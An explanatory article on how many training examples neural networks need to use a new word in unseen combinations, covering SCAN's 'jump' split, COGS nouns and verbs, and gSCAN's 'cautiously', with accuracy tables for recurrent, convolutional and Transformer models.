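# How many examples a neural network needs to use a new word in new combinations

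## What it means to learn a new word from one example

Systematic generalization is the ability to apply what one has learned about some words to other words, in combinations one has never met. In the usual example, a person who already understands "twice", "and" and "again" learns an invented verb, "dax", and can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice and then dax again". Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this case into a test for neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights.

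An experimenter can measure how many examples a network needs by training it on a small language in which one word, the new one, occurs in only k distinct training items, while the other words combine freely. The experimenter then tests the network on combinations of the new word that were absent from training and records its accuracy for each k. A learner that had worked out the rules of the language would score 100% from k = 1 onward, because those rules already cover how the new word combines with others. If the learner relied on resemblance to its training items instead, its accuracy would improve gradually as k grew.

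The answer bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that networks of this kind cannot guarantee systematic generalization. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) still consider this challenge open. The answer also bears on how much data networks need. A person who learns a new adjective from one example can use it in an unlimited number of sentences, and Lake and Baroni suspect that networks need such large training sets partly because they lack this ability.

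### A language of 20,910 commands

The test language, SCAN, has thirteen English words. Each command corresponds to exactly one sequence drawn from six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). Four of the words, "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", are verbs that each stand for one action, so "jump" means JUMP. These verbs are called primitives. Most of the remaining words are modifiers, which change the meaning of whatever they attach to. A command that combines a primitive with other words is called a composed command.

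In the simplest case, "jump twice", the word "twice" means writing the actions of the preceding phrase two times, which gives JUMP JUMP. "Jump around right" means turning right and jumping at each quarter of a full turn, which gives RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. In "jump opposite left and walk thrice", "and" separates two commands that are carried out in order. "Opposite left" means turning left two times before acting, so the first command gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, and the second gives WALK WALK WALK. If "after" replaced "and", the walking would come first.

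None of these rules is specific to one verb. The rule for "twice" applies to any phrase x and produces the actions for x twice in a row. Someone who knows this rule and knows that "jump" means JUMP can work out that "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP without seeing another example.

The grammar has no recursion (no phrase can contain another of its own kind indefinitely), so it generates a finite number of commands. The four verbs can stand alone. Each can also take "left" or "right", which gives eight phrases, and "turn left" and "turn right" bring the number of phrases with a direction to ten. Each of those ten also has a version with "opposite" and a version with "around", for a total of 4 + 10 + 20 = 34 phrases. Each phrase can occur plain, with "twice" or with "thrice", which gives 102. A full command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the grammar generates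 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the "jump" test. Without "jump", the 34 phrases shrink to 27, the 102 to 81, and the commands to 81 + 2 × 81² = 13,203. All of these go into the training set, which therefore contains every combination of "walk", "run" and "look" that the grammar allows. The training set also includes the bare command "jump" with its answer, JUMP. The remaining 7,706 commands, all of which combine "jump" with something else, form the test set. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) reports the same totals of 13,204 distinct training items and 7,706 test items. Researchers still use the split, for example as a worked case in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025).

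Baroni, in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), compares the task to learning "daxing" and immediately understanding "dax twice". The comparison is close, but the test is a little harder than it sounds because the action JUMP is as new to the network as the word "jump". No other training command produces that action, so the network has to process an unfamiliar word and also output an unfamiliar symbol in positions where it has never had to produce it.

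### How a network maps a command to actions

The 2018 experiments used sequence-to-sequence networks, which researchers developed for tasks such as machine translation, where the input and output are both strings of varying length. In these networks, an encoder reads the command one word at a time, and a decoder then writes the actions one at a time.

The encoder represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers unique to that word, and does not use the word's letters. At each word, it combines the embedding with a running summary of the words so far. If wₜ is the embedding of word number t and hₜ is the summary after that word, then hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ), where the weights determine the function f. The last summary, a list of numbers that represents the whole command, becomes the decoder's starting state. The decoder updates this state with its own function, each time taking in the action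 it has just produced, and converts the state into a probability for each possible next action. It stops when it selects a symbol that marks the end of the sequence.

Before training, the embeddings and weights are random, so the list of numbers for "jump" doesn't mark it as a verb or place it near the list for "walk". Any such structure has to come from training. In each training step, the network receives a command and produces a sequence of actions, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight and embedding contributed to the difference between that sequence and the correct one. The training procedure then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. Only examples that contain a word provide evidence about its embedding, and just one example contains "jump".

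Lake and Baroni trained each network for 100,000 steps, with one command per step. They tried 180 configurations, which varied in network type, size and some training details, and trained each from five random starting points. The accuracies they report are averages over runs.

They scored the results by exact-match accuracy, which is the share of test commands for which the network produces every action correctly and stops at the right point. This measure is strict for long outputs. "Jump around left thrice" calls for 24 actions, so a network that got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass on only about 79% of such commands. A network can therefore score low even if its outputs are mostly right. The strictness is still reasonable for testing whether a network has learned a rule, because one that has learned the rule for "thrice" should be able to apply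 it through the whole output.

### Four numbers behind the phrase "one example"

"The network saw one example" can describe very different experiments. Studies differ in at least four quantities, each of which can change independently of the others.

The most directly relevant number is how many distinct training items contain the new word, which is k in the measurement above. Kim and Linzen (2020) call such an item an exposure example in *COGS*, a test set built from a larger fragment of English. It may show the word on its own or inside a sentence. Their main training set has one exposure example for each kind of generalization that depends on one, and they also built a version with 100.

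The number of distinct training items is separate from the number of presentations, which counts every time an item is shown to the network. In the 2018 test, Lake and Baroni gave the single command "jump" roughly 10% of the 100,000 training presentations, or about 10,000, to make sure that the network was thoroughly familiar with it. The other 90,000 were spread over 13,203 commands, or about seven each. So "one-shot" in this experiment means one distinct item shown some ten thousand times. The released data file has the same imbalance. The 2019 paper *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* lists 14,670 training items. Only 13,204 of those are distinct, so the file must hold 1,467 copies of "jump", exactly a tenth of the total.

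Repeating one example does not replace varied examples, but a network may need some repetition to learn the word at all. In a small English-to-French translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy" to the training data and then tested the invented adjective in eight other constructions. With 1 or 10 copies of the sentence, the network translated none of the eight correctly. With 100 or 1,000 copies, it translated one. On SCAN, they found that accuracy was consistently worse without the extra presentations of "jump". Patel and colleagues removed the duplicates because, they said, these do not help significantly. They trained for 150 passes through the data, so "jump" was presented 150 times rather than 10,000, though both experiments count as one-shot.

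Lake and Baroni then added 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 composed commands with "jump" to the training set, while keeping "jump" and its compositions together at 10% of the presentations. With 32 commands added, each of the 33 items, including "jump" alone, would have come up about 300 times if the sampling was even. Since the new word's total share of presentations did not change, any gain in accuracy across the series comes from the variety of the examples.

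A third quantity is the number of other words the network has seen in combination. In SCAN, only three other verbs behave the way "jump" should, which is arguably thin evidence for a general category of verbs, even if those three appear in many thousands of commands. Patel and colleagues tested this by adding invented verbs to the training data, up to a hundred in some experiments, while keeping the single example of "jump" and holding the size of the training set roughly constant. This had a large effect on accuracy. The number of other verbs is easy to overlook because the test can be described as "one-shot" however many there are.

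Finally, an experimenter can put study examples in the network's input at test time, which the network has to use without any change to its weights. The 2018 test had no study examples, and the input was only the command. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), the input contains 14 study examples followed by the command to carry out. These need not all contain the new word. In one of the paper's illustrations, the set shows "skip" only in isolation, while other examples demonstrate how to "jump twice". Willkomm and colleagues varied the number of study examples from 5 to 40 at test time, which also changes the evidence about a whole small language rather than about one word in it.

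Large language models learn new words in this last way whenever a user defines a term in a prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model the definition of an invented word, such as "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence that used it. Before the definition, the prompt included one to five similar examples with other invented words. The table compares this setup with the training experiments.

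| Experiment | Distinct training items with the new word | Presentations of those items | Other verbs trained in combination | Study examples in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni, "jump" alone | 1 | about 10,000 | 3 | none |
| Lake and Baroni, "jump" and 32 composed commands | 33 | about 10,000 in all | 3 | none |
| Patel and colleagues, enlarged vocabulary | 1 | 150 | 100 | none |
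| Brown and colleagues, invented words | none | none | a large share of English | one definition, after 1 to 5 cases with other words |

### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

Each of the common labels refers to a count of only one of these things, and authors differ over which. For word learning, the clearest convention is to count distinct exposure examples. One-shot learning then means learning a word from one such example, few-shot learning means learning it from a handful, and zero-shot describes success on something the learner has had no examples of.

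Researchers call the "jump" test either zero-shot or one-shot, depending on whether they count training examples of the new combination or of the word itself. Lake and Baroni call it zero-shot because the training set contains no composed commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". Patel and colleagues call it "one-shot primitive generalization" because the training set contains one example of "jump". Akyürek and Andreas, in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), also call it one-shot, and keep zero-shot for a different SCAN test, in which "around" and "right" are both familiar and only their combination is new.

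With language models, the labels took on another meaning. Brown and colleagues count the demonstrations of a task in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Zero-shot means an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot means one demonstration, and few-shot means as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), uses the terms the same way. The older sense is also still used. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) reports few-shot learning of the invented nouns "wug" and "wuz", in which further training on several sentences containing the word changes the model's weights.

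Brown and colleagues point out that their test with "Gigamuru" is one-shot with respect to the word but few-shot with respect to the task, because the model has already seen other invented words defined and used.

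## Accuracy on a new verb as its examples fall from thirty-two to one

When the bare command "jump" was the only example of the word, the best network that Lake and Baroni trained in 2018 carried out 1.2% of the composed commands correctly, or about 92 out of 7,706. The same network got at least 95% of its training commands right, so its failure was specific to the new combinations.

This was the best result from a search of 180 configurations, all of them recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the words so far. A third used simple recurrent units. The others used long short-term memory (LSTM) or gated recurrent units (GRU), two designs that learn which parts of the summary to keep and which to overwrite. Half of the configurations also had attention, which lets the decoder use the summaries the encoder made after each word of the command instead of relying on the last one. Lake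 and Baroni combined these options with one or two layers, five layer sizes from 25 to 400 units, and three levels of dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step.

The 1.2% came from a one-layer LSTM with attention. It is a generous figure, because that configuration was chosen for its accuracy on the test commands themselves. The network that did best across all the experiments, a two-layer LSTM without attention, reached only 0.08%, or about six commands. In its median run it got two right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". In both, "jump" comes first and has no modifier, so the correct output begins as it does for "jump" alone.

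### "Turn left" and the random split

Lake and Baroni ran the same test with "turn left" as the command that appeared only on its own in training. The best configuration averaged 90.3%, and the two-layer LSTM that had failed on "jump" averaged 90.0%. They attribute the difference to LTURN appearing in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears in the answer to only one command.

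The test has 1,208 commands, calculated the same way as the 7,706 for "jump", and the network got 45 of them wrong in its median run. All 45 joined two instructions with "and" or "after", and one of the instructions was either "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases). The network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Yet it got "turn left thrice and turn left" right, although that command contains both phrases. Lake and Baroni remark that it is hard to imagine a person with this pattern of understanding. A network that had learned a rule for "and" would have got the 45 commands right too, so an accuracy above 90% is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule.

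The networks did not need most of SCAN to do well on unseen commands in general. When Lake and Baroni divided all the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, the two-layer LSTM got 99.7% of the test commands right. They then cut the training set down:

| Share of all commands in training | Approximate number of commands | Accuracy on unseen commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 210 | 5% |
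| 2% | 420 | 54% |
| 4% | 840 | 93% |
| 80% | 16,700 | 99.7% |

The network learned far more about "jump" from about 840 randomly chosen commands than from 13,204 commands of which only one contained the word. In a random sample, every word appears in many contexts. Since 37% of SCAN commands contain "jump", a random 4% of the dataset includes roughly 300 commands with the word.

A random split also requires less generalization. Even with the 2% sample, every phrase without "and" or "after" in the test had already appeared in training, about eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join familiar phrases in new pairs. In the "jump" test, almost every command contains a phrase that never appeared in training.

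### From one example to thirty-three

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the command "jump" alone might give a network too little information, since it doesn't indicate that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They also tested the configuration that had done best on "jump" alone with composed commands added. Its accuracy was 38.3% with 8 composed commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

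The published text gives no figures for one, two or four added composed commands. An earlier draft gives the whole series, but for a different network, the two-layer LSTM without attention. That network scored 0.1% with one or two composed commands and 4.1% with four. With eight, it scored less than half as much as the network in the published version, and with 32 it scored slightly higher.

Accuracy with few examples depended heavily on how the networks were built and trained. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment because they suspected that a fixed 100,000 training steps could overshoot the best solution. They set aside 10% of the training examples to decide when to stop, and updated the weights after every 32 commands instead of after each one. The table compares their results with the original ones, as average percentages of composed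 "jump" commands carried out correctly.

| Network | "Jump" alone | +1 | +2 | +4 | +8 | +16 | +32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni, published: LSTM with attention | 1.2 | not given | not given | not given | 38.3 | 77.8 | 88.4 |
| Lake and Baroni, draft: two-layer LSTM, no attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 15.3 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Bastings and colleagues: LSTM, no attention | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
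| Bastings and colleagues: LSTM with attention | 7.8 | 40.2 | 37.7 | 50.3 | 62.2 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| Bastings and colleagues: GRU with attention | 12.5 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

For the GRU with attention, a single composed command raised accuracy from 12.5% to 58.2%, a larger gain than Lake and Baroni's network got from eight. The GRU could thus handle more than half of the remaining combinations after seeing two distinct examples of a word, one alone and one in combination. The new training procedure was not better for every network, though. With 32 composed commands, the LSTM without attention reached 21.3% in the rerun, compared with 89.9% for Lake and Baroni's larger version. The number of examples a recurrent network needs to reach a given accuracy therefore depends on both the network and its training.

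All the networks in the table had trained very thoroughly on the other verbs, and the curve depends on that too. A random 1% sample of SCAN contains about 77 commands with "jump", more than twice the 33 in the largest version of this experiment. Yet the two-layer LSTM averaged 5% on unseen commands after training on such a sample, because it had seen just as little of every other word.

Accuracy climbed steadily as the number of examples grew, whereas a rule-learner's would have jumped to near 100%. Lake and Baroni mainly concluded from this that the networks generalize powerfully but lack the "all-or-nothing" behaviour of a system that works by rules.

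Average accuracy probably changes gradually because individual networks were partly right, not because each run made a sudden leap at a different point. Bastings and colleagues report an average of about 58% over three runs, with a spread of plus or minus 12 points. If every run had either mastered "jump" or failed completely, the runs would have differed from one another by up to 100 points.

### The same commands in reverse

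Bastings and colleagues also doubted that high scores on SCAN require much composition. They removed the connection through which the decoder receives the action it has just produced. This should have lowered accuracy if SCAN tested the ability to build a coherent sequence. Instead, the simplified GRU reached 70.9% with one composed command and 99.0% with eight, although it scored only 0.7% with "jump" alone. They argue that a network can solve most of SCAN by moving along the command and translating it piece by piece.

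They then reversed the task, giving the network a sequence of actions and asking for a command that would produce it. Any command with the right result counted as correct. This is harder because the network has to keep track of what it has already written. For example, it can describe walking followed by jumping as "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so it must choose "and" or "after" based on which action it wrote first.

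The networks learned much less from the same examples when inputs and outputs were exchanged. None got more than 0.3% right when "jump" appeared only alone. The GRU with attention reached 5.5% with one composed example and 42.0% with 32, compared with 58.2% and 99.6% in the original direction. The best network, a simple recurrent network with attention, reached 69.1% with 32.

### A new adjective in translation

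Lake and Baroni used their English-to-French test with "daxy" to see whether the problem extended beyond an artificial language. The training set had 10,000 sentence pairs, plus the copies of "I am daxy". The sentences in these pairs had nine words or fewer and began with phrases such as "I am" or "they are".

The eight test sentences included "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy". The training data contained each of these sentence patterns with 22 different endings on average, so only the combination with "daxy" was new. Even with 1,000 copies of the training sentence, the network translated only one test sentence correctly, "he is daxy".

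For comparison, Lake and Baroni tested the adjective "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in the training set. The network translated all eight sentences with "tired" correctly, though it had seen only one of them in training. Here, the network learned to use a word in new combinations from 80 varied examples but not from a thousand copies of one example.

The evidence from translation is thin, however, because it rests on two words and eight sentences. The advantage of "tired", the word with many examples, also disappeared when Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with their own training procedure. Their networks, all with attention, correctly translated 50% to 79% of the sentences with the new word, "daxy", and 63% to 67% of those with "tired". From French into English, they did better with "daxy" (42% to 54%) than with "tired" (21% to 33%).

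The "jump" series is stronger evidence that repetition cannot replace variety, because the new word's share of presentations stayed the same. More variety alone raised accuracy from about 1% to 88%.

### Convolutional networks and Transformers

Recurrent networks were the standard design for translation when Lake and Baroni began their work, but two other designs soon rivalled them. One was the convolutional network, which processes small windows of neighbouring words and stacks layers to cover longer stretches. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) trained a convolutional network on the unmodified "jump" split, using 100,000 random draws from the training commands. The best configuration averaged 69.2% over five runs. It had seen "jump" only as a bare command, yet its accuracy was close to that of Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks with 16 composed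 commands added.

That figure comes from the best of about 2,500 configurations, again chosen by test accuracy. A single configuration that did well on all of Dessì and Baroni's tests averaged about 61% on "jump". Accuracy also varied a good deal with the random starting weights.

When Dessì and Baroni checked whether the network had learned some rules and missed others, they found its errors spread almost evenly over all the words. If it had missed particular rules, it might have handled every command with "twice" and failed on every one with "thrice". The network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run", even though "walk" and "run" follow the same rules in SCAN. Dessì and Baroni concluded that a network can generalize considerably without anything like rule-based reasoning, and that the line between pattern matching and composition may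 be less sharp than the 2018 paper suggested.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, did not do as well. A Transformer represents each word by drawing on all the other words in the command at once, instead of keeping a running summary, and it learns how much weight to give each of them. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) trained four versions from scratch. None exceeded 1.4% accuracy on "jump", though three of the four scored above 99% on "turn left".

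| Network, trained from scratch | "Jump" (%) | "Turn left" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network for each test, Lake and Baroni | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| GRU with attention, Bastings and colleagues | 12.5 | 59.1 |
| Convolutional network, Dessì and Baroni | 69.2 | near 100 |
| Transformer, Furrer and colleagues | 1.0 | 99.6 |
| Universal Transformer, Furrer and colleagues | 0.3 | 99.4 |
| Evolved Transformer, Furrer and colleagues | 0.6 | 100.0 |
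| T5-small without its pretraining, Furrer and colleagues | 1.4 | 45.7 |

An automated search over network designs produced the Evolved Transformer, which has convolutions in its early layers. It scored 0.6%, so adding convolutions to a Transformer is not enough to reproduce Dessì and Baroni's result.

More careful tuning helped only a little. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) searched over many settings and got a standard Transformer to 3.4% on "jump", compared with 100% on the random split. Two design changes modelled on convolutional networks raised the "jump" score to 43.0%. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) compared a wide range of design choices, such as ways of encoding a word's position. At least one combination did well on most of the tasks, but "jump" was among the exceptions. According to the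 paper, the main obstacle is that the network sees the symbol only once or a very few times.

Ali's results in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) agree with the earlier ones. Ali studied weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training and so favours simpler solutions. On a task where small Transformers had to apply two familiar operations in a new pairing, accuracy on new pairs was about 15% when Ali applied weight decay only at the start of training, and as high as 93% when Ali applied it for an equally long stretch in the middle. On the "jump" split, however, two-layer Transformers did not find the compositional solution under any schedule Ali tried. The first task recombines symbols that all occur in many training items, while "jump" occurs in only one.

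Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, used a close variant of SCAN that replaces "twice" and "thrice" with other ways of repeating and reordering phrases. They trained Transformers with about a million weights, from 14 random starting points for each training set. When "jump" was shown only alone and the language had few other verbs, the networks got 0% to 3% of the composed commands right. Accuracy rose steeply once the training data contained dozens more verbs.

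## The same measurement for nouns, adverbs and familiar modifiers

The curve for "jump" describes one kind of word, a verb that stands for a single action. Researchers have made similar measurements for nouns, verbs that change construction and adverbs, and the results vary widely. Small networks handled more than half of the new sentences correctly with a hundred examples of a new noun or verb, but a network of similar design stayed below 5% accuracy with fifty examples of a new adverb.

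### Nouns and verbs in COGS

In COGS, a network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical form, a string of symbols that records who did what. For "a cat smiled", the correct output is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). The small numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x₁ is the cat and x₂ is the smiling. The second half of the formula marks the cat as the agent, the one who acts. In "a hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog is the agent and the cake is the theme, the thing the event happens to.

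Kim and Linzen generated 24,000 training sentences from a grammar whose sentence types make up 70% to 80% of those in ordinary English text. Fifteen words had only one exposure example each. "Hedgehog", for instance, is the subject of one training sentence, "a hedgehog ate the cake", but an object in the test, as in "the baby liked the hedgehog". The network then has to write the hedgehog as a theme for the first time, although it has seen many other nouns in both roles. "Cockroach" is an object in training and a subject in the test. "Shark" appears in training only by itself, paired with its meaning, much like the bare command "jump". Some verbs change construction, so a network that has seen "bless" in an active sentence has to interpret "a muffin was blessed".

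The test covers 21 kinds of generalization, with 1,000 sentences for each. Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two LSTMs from scratch, all with about 10 million weights. One LSTM read each sentence from left to right, and the other read it in both directions. All three got at least 96% of new sentences right when these were of the same kinds as the training sentences. On the 21 harder kinds they did much worse, and improved when the number of exposure examples rose from 1 to 100:

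| Network | All 21 kinds, 1 example (%) | All 21 kinds, 100 examples (%) | 18 kinds that depend on one word, 1 example (%) | The same 18 kinds, 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35 | 63 | 41 | 73 |
| Two-way LSTM | 16 | 50 | 19 | 58 |
| One-way LSTM | 32 | 54 | 37 | 63 |

The totals for all 21 kinds understate the effect of the extra examples, because three kinds do not involve a new word. One of them tests sentences such as "the cake on the table burned", although in training, phrases like "on the table" only followed objects. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence. Extra sentences about hedgehogs contain no information about either problem, and accuracy on these three kinds was between 0% and 2% with both 1 and 100 examples. The right half of the table leaves them out.

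Even among the remaining 18 kinds, the averages combine very different results. The next table shows accuracy after 1 example and after 100 for some of these kinds.

| New word and what changes | Transformer (%) | Two-way LSTM (%) | One-way LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedgehog", from subject to object | 31 → 86 | 5 → 93 | 18 → 91 |
| "Cockroach", from object to subject | 87 → 86 | 28 → 98 | 51 → 97 |
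| "Charlie", from object to subject | 45 → 81 | 2 → 30 | 4 → 32 |
| "Shark", from alone to subject | 17 → 83 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| "Shark", from alone to object | 6 → 82 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| "Bless", from active to passive | 99 → 99 | 45 → 100 | 48 → 100 |
| "Shatter", from "the glass shattered" to "Liam shattered the jigsaw" | 38 → 47 | 3 → 75 | 26 → 94 |

One example was enough for the Transformer to use "bless" in the passive. Kim and Linzen suggest that the training data made this case easy. The data include passives with and without a phrase such as "by Emma", and the logical form of the shorter sentence is the beginning of the longer one's, so the network gets practice at the shorter form from both. The LSTMs got only about half of these sentences right. However, all but seven of the one-way LSTM's 2,591 errors had the right structure. Often the network had learned the construction but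 not the symbol for the new word, so it wrote a correct passive with another verb's symbol, such as "inflate" in place of "bless".

Names were harder than common nouns, even though a name has the simpler logical form. Kim and Linzen have no firm explanation, but point out that the training data contain fewer names than common nouns, and that the names appear less often.

The "shark" rows are the most similar to the "jump" test, and their scores with one example are among the lowest. A noun on its own can make only one training item, so the hundred examples of "shark" were presumably a hundred copies. If so, copies alone raised the Transformer's score in subject position from 17% to 83%. They didn't help the LSTMs, just as a thousand copies of "I am daxy" barely helped the recurrent network in Lake and Baroni's translation experiment. Whether repetition can substitute for variety may therefore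 depend on the type of network.

These figures are averages over five training runs whose results often varied widely, so small differences between cells of the table mean little. For example, a Transformer with nearly five times as many weights averaged only 20% on the full test, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

### "Cautiously" in a grid world

Words in COGS add symbols to the output, whereas an adverb can change the actions that the rest of the command requires. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, tested this with gSCAN, a relative of SCAN in which every command comes with a grid, six cells by six in most of the tests. The grid contains an agent and circles, squares and cylinders of various colours and sizes. The network receives a command, such as "walk to the small circle cautiously", and a symbolic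 description of the grid. It has to write the actions that take the agent to the right object, so the same command can require different actions on different grids.

In gSCAN, an agent told to do something "cautiously" looks both ways before each step. It turns left, turns right twice, turns left again to face its original direction, and then moves. Two steps forward therefore take ten actions instead of two. The language has three other adverbial expressions. "While spinning" adds a full turn at each step, "hesitantly" adds a pause after each step, and "while zigzagging" makes the agent alternate between horizontal and vertical moves on its way to a diagonal target.

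Ruis and colleagues used an LSTM with attention for the command and the actions, and a convolutional network for the grid. The network carried out 97.7% of commands correctly when tested on a random sample of the data. When they limited the number of training examples with "cautiously", it scored 0% with 1 example, 0.47% with 5, 2.04% with 10 and 4.63% with 50. On "jump", Lake and Baroni's network had reached 38% with eight composed commands.

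Training ran for 200,000 steps of 200 commands each, or 40 million presentations of about 368,000 training items. If the sampling was even, the network saw each example of "cautiously" about 110 times. That is far less often than the bare command "jump" was presented in 2018, but close to the number in Patel and colleagues' experiments, where adding more verbs still raised accuracy considerably.

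Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, trained a Transformer that links the words of the command to the cells of the grid. After one example of "cautiously", its agent finished in the correct cell 97.9% of the time, but it never produced a fully correct sequence of actions because it did not move in the way the adverb required.

The correct sequences for "cautiously" average 33.5 actions, compared with 14.4 in training, according to *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023). But a network that got 99% of actions right would still get about 70% of sequences of that length entirely right, so occasional errors cannot account for a score of zero.

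Many examples did not guarantee success with adverbs either. Ruis and colleagues also withheld every command that combined "pull" with "while spinning". The training data contained 68,700 examples of "pull" and 66,229 of "while spinning", and many of the "while spinning" examples used "push", which works similarly to "pull". The network carried out 22.7% of the new combinations. The number of examples is only part of the difficulty with an adverb, because the network also has to separate what it learned about the adverb from the verbs that appeared with it in training.

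Later attempts on "cautiously" mostly gained little. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of methods, a network whose parts are connected according to the command's grammar had the highest one-shot score. In *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, Jiang and Bansal (2021) trained a network to write, beside the actions, two extra rows of numbers that count down the remaining repetitions. *Improved Compositional Generalization* put study examples in the network's input at test time, some retrieved from the training data and others generated for the current grid. But Ruis and Lake (2022) made a large gain in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, where they divided the network into modules and added 150 invented adverbs to its training.

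| Approach | Examples of "cautiously" | Accuracy (%) | Original network with as many examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer linking words to grid cells, Qiu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network connected according to the command's grammar | 1 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Study examples in the input, *Improved Compositional Generalization* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network connected according to the command's grammar | 5 | 10.31 | 0.47 |
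| Modules and 150 added adverbs, Ruis and Lake | 5 | 80.04 | 0.47 |
| Extra rows that count down, Jiang and Bansal | 10 | 4.87 | 2.04 |

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, had GPT-3 translate each command into simple logical facts, from which a separate program worked out the actions. This system correctly handled all of the first 1,000 commands in each gSCAN test, including those with "cautiously". The perfect score does not measure learning, because people wrote the program's rules by hand and the system did not have to infer the adverb's meaning from examples.

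### "Around right", with no new word

"Pull while spinning" joins two familiar expressions. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) measured how many examples a network needs to learn such a combination in the original SCAN language. They used the two-layer LSTM that had done best across Lake and Baroni's experiments and kept the total number of training presentations at 100,000.

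In the hardest version, the training data contained no commands in which a verb comes before "around right". They still included "walk right", "walk opposite right" and "walk around left", along with the same phrases for other verbs. Left and right mirror each other throughout SCAN, so the training data fully determine what "walk around right" should mean. The network carried out only 2.46% of the 4,476 test commands correctly. In one typical error, it turned left once in the middle of four right turns.

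Loula and colleagues removed other phrases in the same way:

| Commands absent from training | Accuracy on them (%) |
|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | 98.43 |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | 47.62 |
| Any verb directly followed by "right" | 23.49 |
| Any verb with "around right" | 2.46 |

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the score for plain "right" was also low. A network that had learned "run opposite right" and "jump around right" mostly could not carry out the shorter "run right". Length may still have contributed to the gap between "opposite right" and "around right", since "opposite right" requires two turns and "around right" requires four, with an action after each.

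The first and last rows of the table differ in whether the network had seen other verbs with "around right". In the "jump around right" test, it had seen the phrase with "walk", "run" and "look", and it extended the pattern to "jump" almost perfectly. Loula and colleagues then added these verbs one at a time and found that a single verb was enough for near-perfect accuracy on the same test.

Adding one verb, however, means adding about 1,100 distinct commands, from "look around right" alone to long combinations with "and" and "after". When Loula and colleagues added fewer of these commands, accuracy on "jump around right" rose gradually with the number added, reaching about 70% with 64 commands and its peak with 512. They took this as a sign that the network was learning from particular cases instead of combining "around" and "right" into a general rule.

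That curve was specific to one network and one way of training it. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) repeated the experiment with another LSTM and two kinds of Transformer, and all three reached 100% with a single example. The case with no examples was harder to solve. In 2021, *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* counted "around right" among the tests that several specialized methods had solved but that were still difficult for conventional networks.

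### Words that name an output and words that transform one

These experiments suggest that a word needs fewer examples if it names a piece of the output than if it transforms the output. This is an inference, since the studies used different languages and networks, but there is a plausible reason for it. "Hedgehog" contributes one symbol to a logical form. The verb and the word order determine where that symbol goes, and the network has already been trained on this with hundreds of other nouns. The network only has to learn which symbol belongs to the new word and that the word behaves like other nouns, and the word's one example contains the symbol. The LSTMs' errors with "bless" fit this explanation, because the structure was almost always right but the symbol was often wrong.

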